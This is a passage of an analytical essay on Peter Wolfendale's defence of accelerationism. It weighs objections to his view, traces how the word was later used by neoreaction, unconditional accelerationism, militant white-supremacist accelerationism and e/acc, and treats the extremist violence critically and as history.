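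Newson finds a gap here. Wolfendale has recently denied that large language models make real inferences and compared them to trained parrots. If fluent speech isn't enough, he must say what else shows that a system reasons. It might be a particular architecture inside the brain, but then he can't dismiss animals simply because they don't talk. Newson suggests that evolution may have produced many kinds of reasoner with different degrees of autonomy. If Wolfendale accepted this, he would have to give up his sharp line between rational and non-rational beings, but he could still claim that a machine could reason.

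Inhumanism is closely tied to Prometheanism, the claim that there are no predetermined limits on how humans may remake themselves and their world. Wolfendale reads the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, as a story about practical knowledge, which let humans leave the place nature had given them. He says theologians later worked hard to put them back in that place. Prometheanism doesn't require perfect control. In 2013, Williams had already rejected the old dream of a predictable, clockwork universe and said that any attempt to master society would have to be experimental.

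These ideas were around when Wolfendale wrote the essay. The *Reader* includes Brassier's *Prometheanism and its Critics* (2014), which links giving up on the future with giving up on the Enlightenment. But the essay's case against Harris doesn't depend on these ideas, so someone who finds inhumanism absurd can still accept its correction of Harris.

### Can technology leave capitalism behind?

Land thinks the left-accelerationist project rests on a mistake. In his 2017 introduction, he calls the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". If commerce and industry drive each other, as in his feedback circuit, then removing commerce also removes what was improving the machines.

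One reply comes from the history of space travel. Williams points out that the great American and Soviet programmes ran in the decades before neoliberalism, and that political pressure and budget cuts then ended them. Neither programme depended on paying customers. Free software is a similar example on a smaller scale, since volunteers wrote a lot of good code before companies paid for it.

This shows that people can develop particular technologies without the market's feedback loop, but not that a whole economy can do so, because taxes on a market economy paid for the American rockets, and the Soviet economy that paid for the others eventually stagnated. Williams's complaint that capitalism produces only better gadgets is also less convincing now, since the AI arms race that Newson describes has produced more than gadgets. Land is probably wrong that the distinction is artificial, but Wolfendale's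 side still has to show what would replace prices and profits in deciding which machines to build.

### Is freedom a left-wing value?

Newson asks why Wolfendale's view of freedom should make anyone a socialist, even if he is right that rational beings are free to set their own goals and change their own nature. Wolfendale says that individual self-transformation depends "to some extent" on collective self-transformation, but a right-accelerationist could reply that dependence on other people is one more natural limit to overcome.

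Newson also doubts that we can use freedom to tell good technologies from bad ones. Wolfendale supports access to hormones and surgery for people who want to change their sex characteristics. Newson supports it too, but her reason is that these treatments reduce distress and advance equality. She contrasts them with Grok, Elon Musk's AI system, which let users generate pornographic images of real people. She argues that telling the two apart requires an idea of justice that takes account of people's actual bodies and needs.

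The principle she quotes from Wolfendale, that "we should care about the freedom of ourselves and others", offers a partial answer. The users who made those images took away other people's control over how they appear in public, so his principle gives grounds to condemn them. It also rules out Land's future, in which only capital's freedom counts. And if reasoning is a social practice, as Brandom holds, a free person needs others who can reply.

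That still falls short of socialism. The citizens of ancient Athens argued with one another while slaves worked in the silver mines. Concern for everyone's freedom would condemn the slavery, but a libertarian shares that concern and thinks markets serve it best. To reach a left-wing position, Wolfendale needs claims about how wages, property and debt limit people's choices. The socialist tradition has such claims, but they come from economics and history, not from his theory of reason. Newson's objection therefore holds against the philosophy by itself.

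### What happens to actual people?

The philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim argued in 2022 that inhumanism sacrifices actual people. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if what matters in a person is an ability that could run on a machine, the rest of her life, including her body and the people she loves, may begin to seem disposable.

Wolfendale can say that this mistakes a claim about where reason could exist for a claim about who is expendable. The office of treasurer can pass to someone else, but that gives nobody the right to harm the current treasurer. Actual people hold the status of rational beings now, and by his principle we should care about their freedom. Here he differs from Land, who was content for humanity to be a temporary host.

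The answer works less well for those who can't give reasons, such as newborn babies and people with severe dementia. Wolfendale could extend protection to them because they will reason one day, or once did, but his theory would need that added. He takes a hard line on animals, and according to Newson even argues against vegetarianism. A view on which pain matters in itself could protect all of them without an added principle.

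There is also a tension in Wolfendale's ethics. If rational autonomy is a status, a quicker mind has no more of it than a slower one. But Newson reports that Wolfendale also wants to maximise freedom and calls his position "surprisingly similar to utilitarianism". If freedom is something to maximise, a machine with far more of it might outweigh a great many people. Wolfendale can answer Fluss and Frim if he treats autonomy strictly as a status, but he would then have to give up some of the maximising.

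## How was the essay received, and does it fit the later movements?

Wolfendale's essay did not circulate widely. Its first known use was in November 2014, when a Wikipedia editor cited it to argue that the encyclopedia's definition of accelerationism was wrong. The Wikipedia article's original author replied in February 2015 that Wolfendale was prescribing a meaning, not reporting how people used the word, then distinguished three usages and proposed a new opening for it. In 2017 a commenter signing as Wolfendale corrected a misattribution to Robin Mackay.

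The reply of February 2015 was a good one. Wolfendale could show what the contributors to the *Reader* had argued, but that doesn't settle what "accelerationism" means, because a word's meaning also depends on how people use it. Usage was moving against him. In March 2015 *Vice* asked in a headline whether consuming like crazy was the best way to end capitalism. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek said in 2016 that he would vote for Donald Trump, whom he disliked, because Trump was more likely to disrupt the status quo, and several commentators called this accelerationism. Chinese dissidents nicknamed Xi Jinping "Accelerator-in-Chief", on the theory that his harsh rule would end the Communist Party sooner.

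Srnicek and Williams gave the word up. In *Inventing the Future* (2015) they avoided it, blaming a "miasma of competing understandings".

### Readers who already agreed

The longest quotation from the essay is in the *U/Acc Primer*, by Matt Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic. Colquhoun placed the essay near the top of its reading list, as evidence that people had been correcting the same mistake since others began making it.

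Colquhoun put an essay by Vincent Garton, a leading writer of unconditional accelerationism, next to Wolfendale's and quoted another later in the list. Garton is just as impatient with the collapse reading, but he disagrees with Wolfendale about its history. Wolfendale began by saying that nobody had ever held the position, while Garton says the belief that things must get worse before they get better has run through modern radicalism for centuries, from the utopian socialist Charles Fourier to Lenin's followers, and that a hundred years ago people called it "catastrophism". Garton is probably right, and his version is easier to defend because he can grant that plenty of radicals have wanted a crash and still deny that accelerationism is about wanting one.

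Other citations are hard to find. *Accelerate*, the 2020 blog essay on free software, mentions a post by Wolfendale but describes it as a criticism of Land, so it may be a different post.

Wolfendale continued to correct other people's accounts of accelerationism. Around 2016 the historian Fred Turner criticised *Inventing the Future*, and Wolfendale answered on Facebook with a list, which e-flux republished as *Peter Wolfendale's Brief 8-Point Response to Fred Turner's Critique of Accelerationism*. Turner had accused Srnicek and Williams of arguing that "commerce and technology will bring about utopia". Wolfendale called this a straw man, replying that they thought technology was broadly emancipatory but had never said anything similar about commerce, which they regarded as a place to fight. Turner had also asked who would sit in the armchairs of a new Cybersyn, the Chilean planning network.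 Wolfendale replied that Turner was judging the system by its control room, which looked misleadingly like the bridge in *Star Trek*. The chairs stood in a circle with no captain's seat, he wrote, and the system was designed around decentralised feedback. One reader commented below the response that a list was "a pretty undignified reply" to a serious article.

Harris mistakenly thought the accelerationists wanted to destroy capitalism by speeding it up, while Turner made almost the opposite mistake and thought they were promoting it. Within a few years, each description fitted some self-described accelerationists rather well.

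### Two questions for four movements

Wolfendale's essay suggests asking anyone who uses the name "accelerationism" what they want to accelerate, and towards what. *Is there a Future for Accelerationism* also starts by asking "what is accelerated in accelerationism?" The answers for four movements are below. Wolfendale doesn't mention any of them in the essay's opening, though he does discuss Land. Only neoreaction existed under its present name in 2014.

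| Movement | Name in use | What goes faster | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoreaction | Before 2014 | Capitalism, once democracy no longer slows it | Machine intelligence beyond human control |
| Unconditional accelerationism | Later 2010s | The loosening of every fixed arrangement, whatever people do | No goal that people can set |
| Militant accelerationism | From about 2017 | Racial conflict | Social collapse, then a white state |
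| Effective accelerationism | From 2022 | Technology, above all AI | Intelligence spreading through the universe |

### Neoreaction and the brake

Neoreaction is a mostly online right-wing movement that rejects democracy and equality. Its best-known writer, the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, proposed running states like companies, each under a chief executive. Land took up these ideas in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). He compared industrial capitalism to a speed machine and complained that the left had spent its history building "an ever more perfectly weighted decelerator" and calling it progress.

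The philosopher Vincent Le, who has written several papers on Land, traces this turn to the financial crisis of 2008. Land saw the government bank rescues as interference with capitalism, and concluded that states could slow it down far more than he had supposed. Wolfendale drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events, because he thought the recovery that followed showed how well capitalism could sustain itself.

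Wolfendale's description of Land as someone who likes capitalism and wants more of it still fits. But it doesn't distinguish Land's theory of capital from his politics, which Colquhoun thinks should be kept apart. The *Primer* treats right-accelerationism as a description of a process and neoreaction as a programme for acting on it. Land himself divided neoreaction into an "inner" faction, which wants a guarded community with a firm identity, and an "outer" one, which only wants to be able to leave. Outer neoreactionaries imagine a patchwork of many small states competing for residents. Colquhoun, who is on the left, had some sympathy for the wish to leave, but thought most of Land's Twitter followers belonged to the inner faction without realising it.

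Capitalism would survive in the patchwork, since companies and markets would carry on. Today's democratic states would not, and people who lost their vote and pension might well call that societal collapse. As with Land's earlier work, Wolfendale's denial is easiest to defend if it is only about the collapse of capitalism.

### Unconditional accelerationism and anti-praxis

Unconditional accelerationists rejected the division into left and right. In Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, Colquhoun writes that the split merely "put different coloured carts before the same horse". The horse stands for the process, which includes capital accumulation, the growing complexity of society, and the loosening that Deleuze and Guattari called deterritorialisation. Both camps had attached a programme to this process and assumed they could direct it.

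"Praxis" is the Marxist word for putting theory into practice, and Garton called his alternative "antipraxis". He argued that human action in any one direction is basically unimportant next to the forces at work. An unconditional accelerationist can only answer the old revolutionary question "What is to be done?" with "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go".

Critics took this as advice to do nothing. Colquhoun disagrees and compares accelerationism to the theory of gravity, which nobody tries to put into practice by jumping up and down. An unconditional accelerationist has no reason to tell a nurse to stop organising a union at her hospital, and may think she is doing something good. He only denies that her union, or any number of unions, will decide where the whole process goes.

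This attitude is coherent, but it rests on a large factual claim. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry changed its refrigerants, and the layer began to recover. Garton could say that this was a small correction that left the larger process alone, but if every success counts as too small to matter, it is hard to know what evidence could count against him.

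The essay's questions also need rewording to fit Garton's view. Wolfendale's phrase "whatever is being accelerated" suggests that somebody is doing the accelerating, but Garton thinks the process accelerates without anyone's permission. The first question therefore becomes what is speeding up, and the question of where it ought to go has no answer. Strictly, this puts Garton outside accelerationism as usually defined, the view that some process *should* go faster. He does agree with Wolfendale that making things worse is beside the point, because he thinks nobody can make the process do anything.

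### Militant accelerationism does seek collapse

Militant accelerationists are neo-Nazis and other white supremacists who want modern society to collapse. They carry out or encourage murders and sabotage, hoping that attacks will provoke reprisals, that frightened people will side with their own race, and that governments will lose control. They expect to build a white state afterwards.

James Mason, an American neo-Nazi, argued for the plan in his newsletter *Siege* in the 1980s, before it was called accelerationism. Members of the Iron March web forum and the group Atomwaffen Division revived his writings in the 2010s. Xenogothic guessed in 2020 that white supremacists had adopted the word "accelerationism" no more than three years earlier. Most people learned of the connection in March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had recommended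 "accelerationism" as a tactic in a manifesto, arguing that comfort and stability prevent revolutionary change.

How the word reached them is uncertain. Zack Beauchamp, writing in *Vox* in November 2019, thought neoreaction was the likely link because its followers mixed online with the wider far right, though he considered Land's ideas about technology otherwise unrelated. Land has also recommended the writings of the Order of Nine Angles, an occult group with ties to Atomwaffen, which makes the connection look closer but doesn't show that he shares the militants' aims. The popular misunderstanding of accelerationism as "make things worse until they break" may also have helped, since people who wanted that could adopt the word without reading any philosophy. Xenogothic admits that it is "hardly a stretch" to connect the tactic of inflaming tensions with accelerationism as most people misunderstand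 it.

The militants don't contradict Wolfendale's claim about the *Reader*, which has no contributor like them. They roughly fit the qualification he made in 2014 about people outside the book. They don't match Harris's summary exactly, since they have no interest in workers expropriating the owners.

But Wolfendale ended the passage by dropping the qualification and saying of accelerationism in general that the transition it aims at "is not societal collapse". That isn't true of everyone who now uses the name. The claim holds only if the militants don't count as real accelerationists, and some of the people with the most reason to exclude them have declined to do so. Xenogothic (2019) calls it "wrong" to say that the far-right version isn't accelerationism, while insisting that "it's not ours". The same post quotes Kronic, the co-editor of the *Reader*, repeating an old remark that "there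 are many accelerationisms".

Bloggers who wrote about accelerationism grew less patient as the militant meaning took over. In December 2021, researchers announced the Accelerationism Research Consortium to study "insurrectionary accelerationism", and in *Accelerationism and Ideological Breakdown* (2021), Xenogothic wearily wondered whether yet another *Vox* article was due. In a follow-up on the Xenogothic blog, Ed Berger compared the word's fate to that of Georges Sorel, the French theorist of political myth. He thought both had become scapegoats for everything that had gone wrong, though he didn't deny that some self-described accelerationists had committed horrifying violence.

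### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos", and the investor Marc Andreessen became its most prominent supporter. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard uncontrolled AI as a grave danger and want governments to regulate it. Supporters of e/acc think slowing down is the greater danger. They expect artificial general intelligence to help end poverty, war and climate change, and they want civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use.

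E/acc is much closer to what Turner thought he had found in Srnicek and Williams. Its supporters do expect commerce and technology to bring about something like utopia, and they want to get there by removing regulations, not by moving to post-capitalism.

Yet all of Wolfendale's denials also hold for e/acc, whose supporters don't want to intensify contradictions, make workers poorer or bring down society. The denials are enough to answer Harris, but they don't distinguish a socialist who wants to repurpose Amazon's warehouses from an investor who wants Amazon left alone. Telling them apart requires Wolfendale's second question, about where the acceleration is supposed to lead.

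Noys describes the aim of e/acc as spreading human consciousness through the universe, "or whatever replaces that consciousness". That could cover both a future in which humans colonise the galaxy and one in which machines do it after humans have gone. Wolfendale conceded that Land's vision might look like doom to everyone but Land, and the same could be said of e/acc if it turns out to mean the second future.

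### What is left of the word

Few people on the left still call themselves accelerationists. According to *Accelerationism and Political Violence*, left-accelerationism has disappeared from the debate, and the movement has become "effectively anti-political" as a result. Its main example is e/acc. By 2023 Xenogothic was writing about the "rise and fall of accelerationism" and denying any wish to salvage it.

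The fullest recent assessment is Noys's *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*. Noys thinks left-accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology but mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical love of technology. He also thinks they took too much from Nietzsche, whose contempt for equality suits the right better. In his view, this helps explain why the name has survived mainly among far-right killers and in the upper levels of the corporate world. He sees in both "the strength and persistence of right accelerationism".

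Noys is right that neither the militant accelerationists nor e/acc belongs to the left, but he makes them sound more alike than they are. He compares the militant killers to the Italian far right of the 1970s, whose attacks were meant to frighten the public into accepting authoritarian rule. The comparison fits badly because the militants want the existing state to fall. They seem to share even less with e/acc, since they have promoted attacks on power stations, which e/acc's supporters need to run their AI.

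Writers are still explaining Land's ideas. In June 2026, for example, *Aeon* published "The no-human future", an essay by Le on Land's accelerationism. But most of the other people Wolfendale defended in 2014 no longer use the word "accelerationism".
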